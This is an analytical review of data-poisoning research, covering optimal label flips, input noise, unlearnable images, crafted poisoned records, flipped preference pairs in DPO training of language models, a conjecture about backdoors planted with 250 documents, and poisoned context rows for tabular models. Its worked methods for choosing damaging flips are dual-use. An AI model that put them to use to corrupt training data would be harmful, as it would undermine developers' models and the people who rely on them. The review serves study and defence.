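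With the hinge loss, the flips that do the most damage to such a classifier are those of records far on the correct side of the boundary. For a record with label y = ±1 and score s, the loss is max(0, 1 − ys), which is zero far on the correct side and grows with distance on the wrong side. A positive record with a score of 4 has a loss of 0 with its true label and 5 with the false one. For a record near the boundary with a score of 0.2, the flip raises the loss only from 0.8 to 1.2. Flipping the distant record therefore leaves a much larger loss for training to reduce by moving the boundary. The distant record is also easier to detect, because nearly all its neighbours have the other label, and cleaning methods make use of this.

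Greedy search becomes impractical for larger datasets. Using it to choose which 1,600 labels to flip among 8,000 images, the 20% rate in Khan and Abusaqer's experiments with random flips, would take about 11.5 million training runs.

### Choosing flips one training step at a time

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) avoids retraining by looking for the flips that would most disrupt the next training step. In its setting, several workers supply records in each round. A server averages the resulting gradients, which point in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and moves the model's parameters the opposite way. A malicious worker can change some labels but cannot alter inputs, add records or send a made-up gradient.

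A small training step along a corrupted gradient reduces the clean loss in proportion to the inner product of that gradient and the gradient from the correct labels. If the inner product is near zero, the step barely changes the clean loss, and if it is negative, the loss rises. The attacker therefore looks for flips that make the inner product as low as possible.

For logistic regression, this problem has an exact solution. Changing the label of an input x from its true class y to another class c lowers the inner product by

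(⟨g_c, x⟩ − ⟨g_y, x⟩)/N,

where N is the number of records in the round and g_c is the part of the honest gradient that concerns the weights for class c. The term ⟨g_c, x⟩ is proportional to how much the honest step would lower the score of class c for this input. The most harmful label is therefore the class whose score is about to fall the most. Suppose the next honest step would lower the score of "1" for an image of a 7 by 0.6 and raise the score of "7" by 0.3. Relabelling the image as a "1" then gains the attacker 0.9.

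The gains from separate flips add up, so the attacker doesn't need to search through combinations. The attacker calculates the best gain for each record, then flips the records with the highest gains until the budget runs out, leaving any with negative gains unchanged. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this choice is optimal for one round if the server averages the gradients. The proof does not cover accuracy at the end of training, since the best flips in one round may make later flips less damaging.

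They compared chosen flips with the same number of random ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training for 200 epochs and averaging six runs. Chosen flips generally reduced accuracy more, both for logistic regression and for a small neural network, though the proof covers only logistic regression. They report substantial damage with as few as 5% of labels flipped. The study plots the accuracies but doesn't tabulate them, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction. The advantage may also depend on how the data were prepared. They scaled every input vector to the same length. Without this scaling, a few large inputs can dominate the ranking, which can make the attack more like random flipping.

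The malicious worker's gradients were on average only 0.04% to 2.8% longer than honest ones, so a server that looks for unusually large updates would probably miss them. The attack also worked against two robust forms of averaging, where it did nearly as much damage as "Little is Enough", an attack in which malicious workers send invented gradients. That comparison matches the share of flipped labels with the share of malicious workers. This somewhat favors label flipping, because an attacker who flips 20% of the labels may control far more than 20% of the data.

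### Why access can matter more than the number of flips

The total budget in this attack is ρ = kb, where k is the share of the data the attacker controls and b is the share of the controlled labels that the attacker may flip. Controlling 10% of the data and flipping all of its labels gives the same ρ as controlling all of the data and flipping 10% of the labels. In tests on images of 0s and 1s, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that for a given ρ, a larger k often did more damage than a larger b.

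An attacker with wide access can choose which labels to flip. Suppose the attacker's gain from flipping a label varies evenly between 0 and 1 across the records. An attacker who controls 10% of the records and flips them all gets an average gain of 0.5 per flip. With two classes, these flips are no different from random ones, because the attacker can choose neither the records nor the new labels. An attacker who controls 20% and flips the half with the highest gains averages 0.75. One with access to every record can flip the top tenth and average 0.95. A compromised labelling tool that touches every record may therefore be more dangerous than a corrupt contractor who mislabels an entire batch, even if both produce the same number of false labels.

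### What the attacker has to know

The attacker in these experiments sees the model's parameters and gradients in every round. Access to the parameters is realistic in federated learning, where participants usually receive the current model to train on their own data. But a single participant would have to estimate the honest gradient, because it also depends on everyone else's records.

A more serious problem is that the attacker chooses new flips in every round, whereas an intruder who edits a company's database before training has to choose once, without knowing how the model will develop. In the experiments, the set of controlled records also changed at random each round, so over 200 epochs the attacker would have had access to nearly every record. A budget of 5% per round therefore gives an attacker more power than 5% false labels in a stored dataset, and the measured losses do not apply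 to that case.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker without access to the model's parameters could train a substitute model on the records they control and choose label flips that harm the substitute. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi expect this to be less effective and do not test it.

*Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning* (Zahir-Ismail and Shukla, 2025) tested cruder attacks that need much less information. In split federated learning, each participant keeps its records and runs the first layers of a neural network, while a server runs the rest. The study used ten participants for MNIST and five for a five-class set of heartbeat recordings, and 20% or 40% of the participants were malicious. The malicious participants did not use the model's architecture or parameters, but they chose classes according to how well the system recognised them.

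In the first attack, malicious participants gave all their records the same label. In the second, they relabelled one well-recognised class as another. In the third, they also relabelled a single class, but used the label of the records whose inputs were furthest away. The table shows test accuracy for one of the study's two ways of dividing each network between participants and server.

| Labels changed by malicious participants | MNIST, 20% malicious | MNIST, 40% malicious | Heartbeats, 20% malicious | Heartbeats, 40% malicious |
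|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.46 | 96.46 | 88.89 | 88.89 |
| All, to a single label | 95.92 | 89.86 | 75.00 | 26.50 |
| One class, to another well-recognised class | 96.13 | 91.35 | 87.42 | 82.62 |
| One class, to the most distant class | 96.09 | 90.77 | 79.77 | 75.46 |

Zahir-Ismail and Shukla conclude that the first attack, which gives every record the same label, is the most damaging, but it also changes many more labels. When 40% of MNIST participants are malicious, it makes about 36% of all labels false, since a tenth of the images already have that label. Accuracy falls by 6.6 percentage points. Relabelling one digit makes only about 4% of labels false, yet it lowers accuracy by 5.1 points, or 5.7 if the new label comes from the most distant class. Per false label, the attacks on a single class do about seven times as much damage.

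The choice of wrong label also appears to matter in the heartbeat results. With one of the five participants malicious, accuracy was 87.42% when the new label was another well-recognised class and 79.77% when it was the most distant class. On MNIST at the same rate, the difference was only 0.04 percentage points, or four test images.

The fall to 26.5% is harder to explain. Two of the five participants assigned a single label to all their records, but if the classes were evenly spread among participants, roughly 60% of the records in each of the other classes would still have the correct label. A learner that followed the majority label within each class would have classified them correctly. The network did not, so the number of false labels alone cannot explain the fall.

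### Flipped preferences in language-model training

Developers often train language models on preferences, which they collect by showing a person two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers is a label flip, and an attacker who can make only a limited number of swaps must likewise choose which pairs to target. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) studied this problem for direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. DPO trains the model directly on these pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference model.

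The analysis uses a simplified model that scores an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Let v be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one. Swapping the two answers changes the pair's gradient by a fixed multiple of v, whatever the model's current parameters are. An attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every swap before training begins. The effect is small when the two answers are nearly identical and grows as their features differ more.

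An attacker who wants training to settle at particular target parameters can choose the swaps in advance, which removes part of the need to watch the model during training. The overall gradient at those parameters must be zero, so the swaps have to cancel the gradient that the clean data would produce there. The attacker must again search over combinations of pairs, this time to find a set whose vectors v add up to a known total.

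In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues flipped 48,000 (30%) of 160,000 preference pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They describe this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. They measured the damage as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between models trained on the clean and flipped data, which is zero if both models assign the candidate answers the same probabilities. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest effect, the divergence for ordinary DPO was 0.155.

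The developer can calculate the same ranking, because the length of v does not depend on which answer is labelled "preferred". Removing the 48,000 highest-ranked pairs before training, without trying to identify the false ones, cut the divergence to 0.018. This was close to the best case for the defence, because the attacker had flipped exactly the pairs that it removes. Against an attack that steered the model towards a chosen target, removal brought a much smaller improvement, from 0.1296 to 0.1176, when both versions also had a penalty for moving far from the reference model.

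The defence needs an upper limit on the number of flips, and setting it too high wastes good data. In further tests on three datasets, the loss of clean pairs and the added penalty could outweigh the benefit when the attacker flipped fewer labels. The main experiments trained a weighted sum of 384 text features, not a full language model. KL divergence measures how much the answers changed, not whether they became worse or more harmful.

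## Noise added to the inputs

An attacker can corrupt a record without changing its label by changing its input from x to x + δ, where δ is the added noise. Random noise pushes different records in different directions, so much of the effect cancels out, whereas an attacker who computes δ can push every chosen record the same way. The difference is large for images. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, a shift in the direction of a linear classifier's weight vector moves the score about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as far as a typical random shift of the same length.

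### How random noise flattens a fitted line

Suppose an engineer predicts a pump's power use y from its temperature x. The true relation is y = βx plus some error, and the engineer estimates the slope β by least squares, which divides the covariance of x and y by the variance of x. The clean readings have variance σ². An attacker now adds noise with mean zero and variance s² to a share α of them. The noise has nothing to do with power use, so the covariance stays at βσ², but the variance of the readings rises to σ² + αs². The estimate becomes

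fitted slope = β × σ²/(σ² + αs²).

Adding noise with twice the temperature's standard deviation to 10% of the records makes αs² equal to 0.4σ², and the slope falls to 1/1.4, or 71%, of its true value. The altered temperature readings lie far to either side while their power values stay in the usual range, so the line flattens to pass closer to them. Collecting more data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong slope. Random noise in y is less of a problem because, on average, it changes neither the covariance of x and y nor the variance of x.

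The reduction in slope depends only on the product αs², so an attacker who controls fewer records can compensate by adding larger noise. Someone who controls 1% of the readings can add noise of 20 standard deviations and cut the slope to 20% of its true value, but a simple range check would catch most of those readings.

A flatter line does not necessarily make a worse classifier. If the engineer codes two equally common classes as +1 and −1 and predicts the class from the sign of the fitted line, the line crosses zero at the same temperature however flat it is. Accuracy falls when noise affects some inputs more than others. For example, two classes might differ equally in two independent measurements, with class averages one standard deviation above and below zero on each. The best classifier gives both measurements equal weight and is wrong 7.9% of the time. Adding noise with a standard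 deviation of two to the first measurement in 10% of the records cuts that measurement's weight to 71% of the other's and raises the error to 8.2%. More noise can raise the error to at most 15.9%, the error of a classifier that uses only the second measurement.

Random label flips preserve the expected ranking of classifiers, as Diochnos explains, but input noise does not always preserve it. In the example with two measurements, the unequal weights have lower squared error on the noisy data but do worse on clean data.

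### When noise helps

Developers sometimes add noise to their own training data. For a linear model with weight w, averaging the squared loss over the noise gives

average of (y − w(x + δ))² = (y − wx)² + w²s².

The extra term penalises large weights, exactly as weight decay does. Bishop showed in 1995 that small input noise has a similar effect on neural networks, where it discourages outputs that change steeply with the input.

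Such a penalty is useful when data are scarce, because a model fitted to a few records also fits their random errors. Suppose the true slope is 1, x has a standard deviation of 1, and the error in y has a standard deviation of 3. With 20 records, the least-squares slope has an expected squared error of 9/20, or 0.45. Shrinking every estimate to 71% of its value adds bias but reduces random variation, and the expected squared error falls to 0.31. With 2,000 records, the estimate varies little even without shrinking, so the added bias outweighs the reduction in variation. Shrinking raises the expected squared error from 0.0045 to 0.084, almost 19 times as much.

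A developer who adds noise to the inputs can test several noise levels on held-out data and keep the best. Developers usually draw new noise each time training uses a record, so that its random effects average out. When an attacker adds the noise, the developer does not choose the level, and the noise values stay fixed in the stored records.

### Comparing wrong inputs with wrong labels

Whether wrong inputs or wrong labels do more damage depends on the size of the input noise. For a line fitted to labels coded as +1 and −1, random flips at rate η multiply the slope by 1 − 2η. Flipping 14% of the labels flattens the line as much as adding noise of two standard deviations to 10% of the inputs. If the noise on those inputs doubles to four standard deviations, the equivalent is flipping 31% of the labels.

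Published comparisons rarely settle whether label noise or input noise does more harm. Sheikh, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Defending the Defender*, repeat a finding by Shanthini and co-workers that label noise had a greater impact than input noise on three medical datasets. The original paper tested boosting algorithms, which combine many weak classifiers into a strong one, at noise levels from 5% to 20%. The journal *Soft Computing* retracted the paper in November 2024 (*Retraction Note*, Shanthini, Vinodhini and colleagues, 2024), so the finding should not be used as evidence.

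In *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) corrupted inputs and labels separately in tables of loans, telephone customers and survey answers. They trained five kinds of classifier and averaged five runs for each setting. When they corrupted only the training inputs, most models tolerated some noise and then deteriorated quickly. On the survey data, the decline steepened once input quality fell below 0.8, on a scale where 1 means clean, and the models eventually did worse than a simple baseline. The linear models trained on the telephone data lost little performance at first, then suddenly fell to the level of always guessing the more common class. A small neural network trained on the loan data was the exception, losing more than 10% of its score after only a little noise.

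However, the study's pollution levels mean different things for inputs and labels. At a level of 20%, a fifth of the records get a wrong label. For categorical inputs, such as contract type, a fifth of the entries in every column change. The telephone data have 16 such columns, so if the errors were independent, only 3% of customers would keep all 16 entries intact. Every numerical input gets noise in proportion to the column's average, although the slope formula shows that the damage depends on the column's spread. Two columns that both average 100 get the same amount of noise even if one normally varies by 5 and the other by 50.

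A stress test of intrusion detection is even harder to interpret. In *FortiNIDS*, Alajaji (2025) trained random forests and gradient boosting, another method that combines decision trees, to recognise denial-of-service attacks in 37,000 records of network traffic. The "random poisoning" test added Gaussian noise to half of the training records, shifted their inputs and flipped up to 90% of their labels, all at once. The "label poisoning" test relabelled 30% of the benign records as malicious.

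The combined test cannot show how much damage the noise did. If 90% of the altered half had false labels, 45% of all labels were false, enough to do great harm without any noise. The combination could also have done less damage than the flips alone, because noise can move a mislabelled record away from genuine traffic, into a region where its false label affects few predictions.

Comparing the two tests does not separate the effect of the noise from that of the flipped labels, because the tests also differ in how many labels they changed and how they chose them. Label poisoning changed only about 10% of all labels, all in one direction, and chose the records by the model's confidence. Separating the two effects would have required four training sets: a clean one, one with only the noise, one with only the flipped labels, and one with both on the same records.

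Alajaji's figures also conflict. In one part of the results, gradient boosting scores 96.60% after label poisoning and 91.70% after random poisoning, so the mixture looks worse. In another, it scores 87.42% after label poisoning and 95.50% after random poisoning.

### Noise in most of the pixels

Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of random input noise on its own much more clearly in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*. They kept every label correct and replaced each pixel of each training image, with probability p, by a random shade of grey. They trained small networks with three hidden layers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), tested them on clean images, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

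With three quarters of the pixels replaced, people can hardly recognise the images, but the networks still correctly classified 80% to 90% of clean digits and 70% to 80% of clean images from the other two datasets. With 80% replaced, accuracy was about 70% or more on all three datasets. It fell to the 10% expected from guessing only when almost every pixel was random.

The networks could do this because the noise averages out over many images. For example, a pixel's average brightness might differ by 0.5 between two digits, on a scale from 0 to 1. If nine tenths of the pixels are random, the averages of the noisy images still differ by 0.05. With 6,000 images per digit, the random error in each average is only about 0.004, so the difference is still easy to detect. Tahmassebpur and colleagues proved that, under heavy noise, a very wide network approaches a simple rule that compares each new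 image with the average training image of every class and picks the closest match. The small networks in their experiments behaved nearly the same way.

In their formula, the useful part of the network's output grows in proportion to the number of images per class and to the share of pixels that survive, while the random part grows only with the square root of the number of images. The number of images needed to keep the same ratio between the two parts is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the surviving share, so halving that share requires four times as many images. Random label flips follow the same rule, with 1 − 2η in place of the surviving share.

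The experiment corrupted every training image. An attacker who can alter only 10% of the images would probably do much less damage with the same noise, because the rest stay clean. But noise also does unusually little damage with these datasets because their images are centred. The average of many 7s still looks like a 7, whereas the average of many photographs of dogs is a blur.

Tahmassebpur and colleagues found that, for each level of test noise on MNIST, accuracy was highest when the training images had about the same level of noise. A developer who expects noisy sensor data in use may therefore do better by training on noisy data than on clean data. For any given training set, though, the networks were always most accurate on clean test images.

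### Images that teach the wrong lesson

Computed noise can ruin a training set while remaining almost invisible. In 2021, Huang and colleagues introduced "unlearnable" images to help people stop others from training models on their photographs. The owner makes a small change to each image before publishing it and leaves the label correct. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) describes the general aim as finding changes, within a fixed size limit, that make a model trained on the altered images do badly on clean ones. The change can be the same for every image in a class or different for each image.

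Huang and colleagues chose changes that make the training loss as small as possible. A record with a loss near zero gives the training algorithm almost nothing to correct. The network learns to predict the label from the added pattern, and it learns little about what a dog or a ship looks like. It then classifies clean images poorly because they lack the pattern.

A faint pattern spread over many values can outweigh everything else in an image. Suppose the owner adds or subtracts 3% of the brightness range at each of an image's 3,072 values, using the same random pattern of pluses and minuses for every dog. A network can detect the pattern by adding the values where the sign is plus and subtracting those where it is minus. The pattern raises this total by 0.03 × 3,072, or about 92. If ordinary pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the total varies by only about 14 between clean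 images. The pattern therefore predicts the label almost perfectly, although no single value has changed enough for a person to notice.

The shortcut stops working when part of the data is clean. If a fifth of the dog photographs carry the pattern, the network still has to classify the others, and it can reduce its loss on them only by learning what dogs look like. The altered photographs contribute little to this learning, but they do not prevent it. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, cite Huang and colleagues' results among those in which accuracy falls noticeably only at high poisoning rates, in some cases with more poisoned records than clean ones.

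One photographer cannot spoil a large web dataset in this way, though the method may still keep a model from learning much from that photographer's own pictures. This protection may not last, because developers can switch to a different training method and the owner cannot change copies that others have already downloaded. Critics quoted by Lu and colleagues say that unlearnable images provide "a false sense of security".

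### Crafted records and modern networks

Most attackers cannot alter a whole dataset, but they may be able to add some records of their own. In 2022, Lu and colleagues looked for the additions that would most reduce a neural network's accuracy. As with chosen label flips, the attacker has to predict how the added records will affect training. Earlier attacks computed these records one at a time, which takes too long for large networks. Lu and colleagues trained a second network to generate tens of thousands of poisoned records at once, and used the curvature of the loss to predict how the developer's trained model would change.

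The attack did modest damage on CIFAR-10, where a ResNet-18, a widely used image network, lost 5.54 percentage points of accuracy when the attacker added 3 crafted records for every 100 clean ones, a poisoning rate α of 2.9%. The next table gives the results on MNIST at the same rate. For comparison, its last column shows the results when the team changed the model's parameters directly instead of poisoning the data, by an amount as large as the parameters themselves.

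| MNIST test accuracy (%) | Clean | Crafted records added | Parameters overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35 | 89.56 | 21.48 |
| Neural network | 98.04 | 96.54 | 31.14 |
| Convolutional network | 99.13 | 98.02 | 12.98 |

The crafted records moved the parameters of logistic regression by 2.45 times their original size, further than the overwriting did, but reduced accuracy by less than three points. Very bad models clearly exist within that distance of the original parameters. The 2023 study examined whether poisoning is unable to produce such models or the attacks were too weak to do so.

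### A threshold for reaching a chosen model

For training to settle at parameters the attacker chose, the gradient of the added records must cancel the gradient of the clean data at those parameters, as with swapped preference pairs. Lu and colleagues showed that this cancellation can be impossible below a certain ratio of poisoned to clean records, whatever the poisoned records contain.

The reason is easiest to see in two-class logistic regression. Let t be a record's score under the target model, positive if the model agrees with the record's label. The record contributes −t/(1 + eᵗ) to the gradient along the direction of the target model's weights. This contribution has a minimum of about −0.28, at t = 1.28. If the clean records contribute a positive average of A, each poisoned record can cancel at most 0.28, so the attacker needs at least A/0.28 poisoned records for every clean one.

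Suppose the attacker wants a model that misclassifies 20% of the clean records, with a score of −2 on each of those and +2 on the rest. The misclassified records contribute 1.76 each and the correctly classified ones −0.24, for an average of 0.16. The attacker needs 58 poisoned records for every 100 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 37%.

If A is negative, the attacker can reach the target at any rate above zero, because an extreme input with the wrong label can contribute as large a positive amount as the attacker wants. Halving all the weights in the example leaves every decision the same but changes the scores to −1 and +1, and the average contribution becomes −0.07. The attacker can then get the same 20% error with very few poisoned records, provided that nothing limits how extreme their inputs are. The threshold therefore applies only to an exact set of parameters, and a less confident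 model with the same accuracy may have a much lower one. Pixels and sensor readings do have limits, which can only make a given target harder to reach.

Least-squares regression has no threshold poisoning rate. A single record's gradient is unbounded in both directions, so an attacker who can make records arbitrarily extreme can reach any target by poisoning any fraction of the data above zero. Similarly, noise of 20 standard deviations on 1% of the readings flattened the engineer's line.

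Lu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that if poisoning can produce a given linear classifier, it can often do so with just two distinct records repeated many times. Removing duplicates would defeat this simple attack. For targets above the threshold, Lu and colleagues developed Gradient Canceling, which adjusts the poisoned records until the total gradient at the target is close to zero. They tested it on models from logistic regression to deep residual networks. With targets taken from overwritten models, it did more damage than earlier poisoning attacks.

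The requirement that the gradients cancel may also help explain why Souly and colleagues could plant a backdoor with only 250 documents. Clean text lacks the trigger, so the clean gradient for a model with the backdoor would be close to zero, and a few poisoned documents could cancel it. This is a conjecture for language models, because the threshold formula applies to simple linear classifiers and the backdoor experiments did not measure gradients.

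## Damage that average accuracy hides

An attacker who wants a model to make only one kind of mistake, such as misclassifying trucks as cars, can leave most of its predictions unchanged. In a class-directed label-flipping attack, the attacker would relabel some of the training records of trucks as cars. Overall accuracy may barely change, because it weights each class by its number of records.

### How much accuracy one class can cost

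Let βₖ be the share of test records in class k, and rₖ the recall for that class, meaning the share of its records that the model gets right. Overall accuracy is the sum of βₖrₖ over all classes. If recall on a class of size β falls from r to r′, the class's own errors lower accuracy by β(r − r′), which can't exceed β. Losing a class that makes up 2.7% of the test set therefore lowers accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points, and by only 1.6 if the clean model recognised 60% of its records. The loss of a larger class is easier to notice because it can lower accuracy more. When malicious participants in Zahir-Ismail and Shukla's study relabelled one MNIST digit, accuracy could fall by 5 points because each digit makes up about a tenth of the images.

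This limit covers only errors on the target class. Relabelling trucks as cars might also make the model mistake buses for cars, which would lower accuracy further. Relabelling cars as trucks can do much more damage. If cars make up 84.4% of the test set and the model starts to misclassify 5% of them as trucks, accuracy falls by 4.2 points. Relabelling trucks as cars can also reduce errors on other classes. A model that never predicts "truck" never mistakes a car for one, so accuracy can hold steady or rise even though the model gets every truck wrong.

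### Trucks that count as cars

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small convolutional network to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. About 8,100 of the recordings are of cars and about 260 are of trucks. The rest are of trams, buses, motorcycles and bicycles. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars and trained the network with three random seeds. On average, the poisoned networks classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars. Overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without poisoning.

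Dahme gives the poisoning rate as 0.5%, which is 48 of the 9,600 recordings. But the training set held only about 182 trucks, so the attack flipped 26% of the truck labels.

The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 39 trucks, of which the three networks classified 36, 38 and 38 as cars. Dahme's 95% confidence interval for the attack's success rate, 88% to 100%, reflects the variation between these three runs but not the uncertainty from testing on so few trucks. For a single run with 37 mistakes in 39, a standard interval for a proportion is 83% to 99%. Even a network that mistook 83% of trucks for cars would be useless for detecting trucks, so the small test set does not undermine the main result.

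The unchanged accuracy is harder to explain. If the clean network had recognised the trucks, misclassifying 37 of them in a test set of about 1,440 recordings would have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points. Dahme argues that a drop of this size is smaller than the variation between training runs, but gives no figure for that variation. Errors would have risen from roughly 180 to 216, and anyone comparing the two networks recording by recording would have noticed.

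Accuracy did not fall, perhaps because the clean network already recognised few trucks, possibly mistaking them for buses, or because the poisoned networks made fewer mistakes on other vehicles. A confusion matrix, which counts the model's answers for each true class, would show which explanation is right, but Dahme does not publish one. The clean accuracy is unimpressive, because a program that always answers "car" would score 84.4%. If the clean network got every car right, it recognised only about a fifth of all other vehicles.

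Flipping more labels made little difference. The success rate was 94.9% with 96 flips and 95.7% with 192, although the figure of 192 flips can't be right as described, since the training set contained fewer trucks than that. Dahme also tried to plant a backdoor by adding a white square to the spectrograms (pictures of the sound) of the 48 relabelled trucks. The network classified 37 of the 39 test trucks as cars whether or not they carried the square, so the square had no effect beyond that of the flipped labels.

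### Network attacks that pass as normal traffic

Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues reported a very different pattern in *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026). They trained a simulated quantum circuit with only 24 adjustable parameters to recognise traffic from denial-of-service attacks, in which many computers flood a target with requests. Of the 2,000 training and validation records, 1,134 were attacks, and the team relabelled some of these as benign. At each flip rate, they trained five versions of the detector and chose the one with the highest validation accuracy. The table shows the chosen version's errors and the average accuracy of all five.

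| Attack labels flipped | Number of flips | Attacks missed | False alarms on benign traffic | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56 | 0% | 11.1% | 86.8% |
| 10% | 113 | 0% | 5.1% | 90.2% |
| 15% | 170 | 38.7% | 2.8% | 76.4% |

This damage shows up in overall accuracy because attacks make up 284 of the 500 test records. At the highest flip rate, the chosen detector missed 110 of those attacks, which alone lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points.

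The error rates imply that accuracy rose at the lower flip rates, from 92.2% of test records for the chosen clean detector to 95.2% with 5% of attack labels flipped and 97.8% with 10%. Ajmal and colleagues suggest that the flips made the detector more likely to answer "benign". This may have removed false alarms at low flip rates before higher rates began to let attacks through.

Differences between training runs make the sudden change at 15% hard to interpret. On clean data, each of the five runs scored near either 92% or 75%. The reported average of 85.5% is consistent with three good runs and two poor ones. With 15% of attack labels flipped, all five scored close to 76%. If each run still had a two-in-five chance of a poor result, all five would be poor only about 1% of the time. The flips therefore probably had an effect, but training on clean data sometimes produced similar accuracy.

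The validation labels contained the same share of flips, but this does not explain the result. A perfect detector's predictions would have differed from 8.5% of those labels, while those of a detector that misses 39% of attacks would have differed from about a quarter, so selection would almost certainly have favored a good detector if any of the five runs had produced one.

### Why one experiment has a threshold

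Flips in one direction, which Diochnos calls one-sided classification noise, move the best decision boundary. Suppose an input has a true probability p of being an attack, and the attacker relabels a share ρ of all attacks as benign. The formula in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) then gives the probability that its recorded label is "attack" as (1 − ρ)p. A classifier that follows the more likely label answers "attack" only if

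(1 − ρ)p > 1/2, or p > 1/(2(1 − ρ)).

When no labels are flipped, the classifier answers "attack" if the probability of an attack is above 50%. Flipping a share ρ of the attack labels raises this cut-off to 59% when ρ is 15% and to 68% when ρ is 26%. When ρ is 50%, the cut-off reaches 100%, so the classifier never answers "attack". By contrast, *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) shows that symmetric flips leave the best decision unchanged as long as the flip rate stays below a limit.

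If the classes are well separated, few inputs have probabilities near the cut-off, so moving the cut-off changes few predictions until ρ approaches one half. The theory in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) likewise predicts an S-shaped fall in clean accuracy. The steep part is at a flip rate of s/(s + 1), where s is the number of wrong classes that receive the false labels. If only one class receives them, this rate is 50%. Both the truck classifier and the traffic detector failed at flip rates well below 50%.

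The rarity of trucks helps explain their early loss. Cars are 31 times as common, so a sound has to be 31 times as typical of trucks as of cars before "truck" is the better answer. Flipping a share ρ of the truck labels divides this requirement by 1 − 2ρ, which raises it from 31 to 66 when ρ is 26%. Many truck recordings may not meet that requirement. In the traffic data, attacks outnumber benign records, and flipping 15% of the attack labels raises the corresponding requirement only from 0.76 to 1.09, which an input that clearly resembles an attack easily meets. The traffic threshold therefore probably depends more on how the small circuit trains than on the balance of the labels.

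The two studies also tested ranges that didn't overlap, since Dahme's lowest rate, 26% of trucks, was higher than the highest rate in the traffic experiment. If the truck classifier had tolerated 18 false labels (10%) and then failed suddenly, Dahme's tests would have missed the threshold.

How sharp a threshold looks may also depend on how similar the test inputs are. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers an attacker who wants to change the result for a single input, such as a loan applicant who wants one application approved. It defines robustness as the smallest number of training labels that must change before some classifier in the developer's chosen family gives the answer the attacker wants, so each test input has its own threshold. Flooding attacks from the same software may look so alike that many go undetected at about the same flip rate.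 Accuracy on trucks of different sizes and ages would fall more gradually.

### False labels in a model's context

A tabular foundation model is trained on many tables and can then classify rows of a new table without further training. It receives labelled example rows, called the context, along with each query. An attacker who can edit the context can therefore change predictions without altering the model's parameters or its original training data.

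In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, on network traffic. The context held 2,000 rows, half benign and half malicious, and the team relabelled some of the malicious rows as benign. On CIC-IDS2017, the source of Ajmal and colleagues' data, both models kept at least 99% accuracy at flip rates up to 10%. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 still scored 98.9%, but TabICL fell to 88.2%. At the same rate on a second dataset, TabPFN-2.5 scored 99.6% and TabICL scored 86.9%.

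Nassiri and colleagues describe the 20% as a share of the malicious rows, which would mean 200 flips, but in their backdoor experiment the same symbol means a share of all rows in the context, which would mean 400. It is unclear which applies here. With 200 flips, an input needs to be 1.7 times as typical of malicious traffic as of benign traffic to count as malicious. With 400, it needs to be five times as typical, and 40% of the malicious rows are flipped, which is close to the theoretical tipping point and would make TabICL's loss much less surprising.

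Nassiri and colleagues report only overall accuracy for this attack, though they describe the damage as broad degradation. Because every flip changed a malicious label to benign, most of the new errors were probably missed attacks. If half of the test rows were malicious and all of TabICL's errors on CIC-IDS2017 were of this kind, it missed about 24% of attacks. Its accuracy also had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across the five trials, compared with 0.3 for TabPFN-2.5. XGBoost, a conventional model, kept its 99.8% accuracy throughout, but the team trained it on clean labels, so its score does not measure its resistance to flips.

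### Explanations that change while accuracy does not

Hospitals may want to know why a model predicts that a patient is at risk, so researchers have built tools that estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction. Imam (2024), in *Adversarial Examples on XAI-Enabled DT for Smart Healthcare Systems*, tested how label flipping affects these estimates. The models predicted strokes from details such as age, body mass index and type of work. Imam relabelled 25 two-year-olds as stroke patients, equal to a tenth of the 250 real stroke cases. A random forest's accuracy stayed at 88%.

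The explanations changed more. Before the attack, the explanation tool ELI5 ranked age first and body mass index second. Afterwards, it ranked type of work second. The weight for type of work rose from −0.376 to +1.227, while the weight for age hardly changed. SHAP, another explanation tool, moved gender into second place instead. The higher weight for type of work makes sense if that field identifies small children, who have no job. In that case, ELI5 exposed a false rule the model had learned, and a doctor who saw it would have had good reason to check the data.

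Some of the flips seem to have reached the test set. It contained 173 stroke cases before the attack and 190 afterwards, while the number of other cases fell by 17. If Imam split the data the same way both times, only eight false labels were left in the training set. The forest's recall on stroke cases rose from 24% to 27%, probably because classifying relabelled toddlers as stroke patients now counted as correct. Imam also used SMOTE, which balances the classes by creating synthetic records similar to those in the smaller class. This could have turned each false stroke case into several.

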